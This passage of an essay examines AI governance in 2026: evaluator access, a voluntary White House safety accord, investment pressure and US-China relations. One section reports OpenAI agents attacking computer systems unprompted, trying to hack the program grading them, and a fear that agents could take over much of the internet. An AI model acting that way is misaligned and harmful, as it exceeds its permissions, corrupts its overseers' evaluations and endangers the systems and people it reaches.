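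Checking any of these requires companies to give outsiders access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The race model suggests a further problem with openness, since each company can learn from published scores exactly how close its rivals are. But Armstrong and his colleagues also recognise that secrecy can destroy the trust an agreement needs. If the companies intend to agree on limits, openness seems the better risk, because without it nobody could tell whether the others were keeping their promises.

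### What the governments want

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The pact is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the White House said in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. It also said that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

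These steps cost money but barely slow development. An auditor may find a reason to delay a model, but the accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, and Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On the same day, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

In November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This probably means the administration will refuse to slow down much unless China does. Taken literally, the condition would let the country give up its entire three-month lead, since it would then only be level with China, but nothing else the administration has done suggests that it intends this.

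Private investment adds to the pressure against holding back. By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, much of it on data centres, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Some of those commitments are leases of up to 30 years, and the companies that signed them need revenue from better models to pay the rent. A long pause would threaten that revenue much more than an audit would.

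China's official position is that AI should stay under human control and that all countries should take part in governing it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. American export controls on chips are such barriers, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. China could reasonably reply that the United States is asking it to agree to slow down while also using export controls to force it to.

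The two governments have found something smaller to cooperate on. In September 2026 the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline costs almost nothing and reveals little about either side's models, but like the 2023 initiative, it does not commit China to slow down.

So the United States does not now meet the condition that its government both see the case for holding back and act on it. Officials have instead accepted a case for having companies spend. The American position also gives China little reason to slow down first, because doing so would only lengthen the American lead.

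### What the break-ins changed

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Less severe incidents occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

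The Hugging Face incident had a fairly clear effect on companies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, gives it as one of two reasons for stronger safeguards. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Amodei says the incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors convinced him to call for a slower pace. Both decisions came within about two months of the incident.

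The federal response was weaker. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the safety failures, and a few days later Trump announced a federal task force on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). But the accord relies on self-regulation, and there is little sign of new public money for AI safety. California and New York had already passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025, so the break-ins can't have prompted them. In November Amodei was still suggesting principles for legislation, including required testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

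After the Moscow coup of 1991, by contrast, Congress soon authorised public money. The Soviet successor states could not pay for the work. The companies behind the break-ins, however, are American and extremely rich, so it was easy for Washington to ask them to fix the problem at their own expense.
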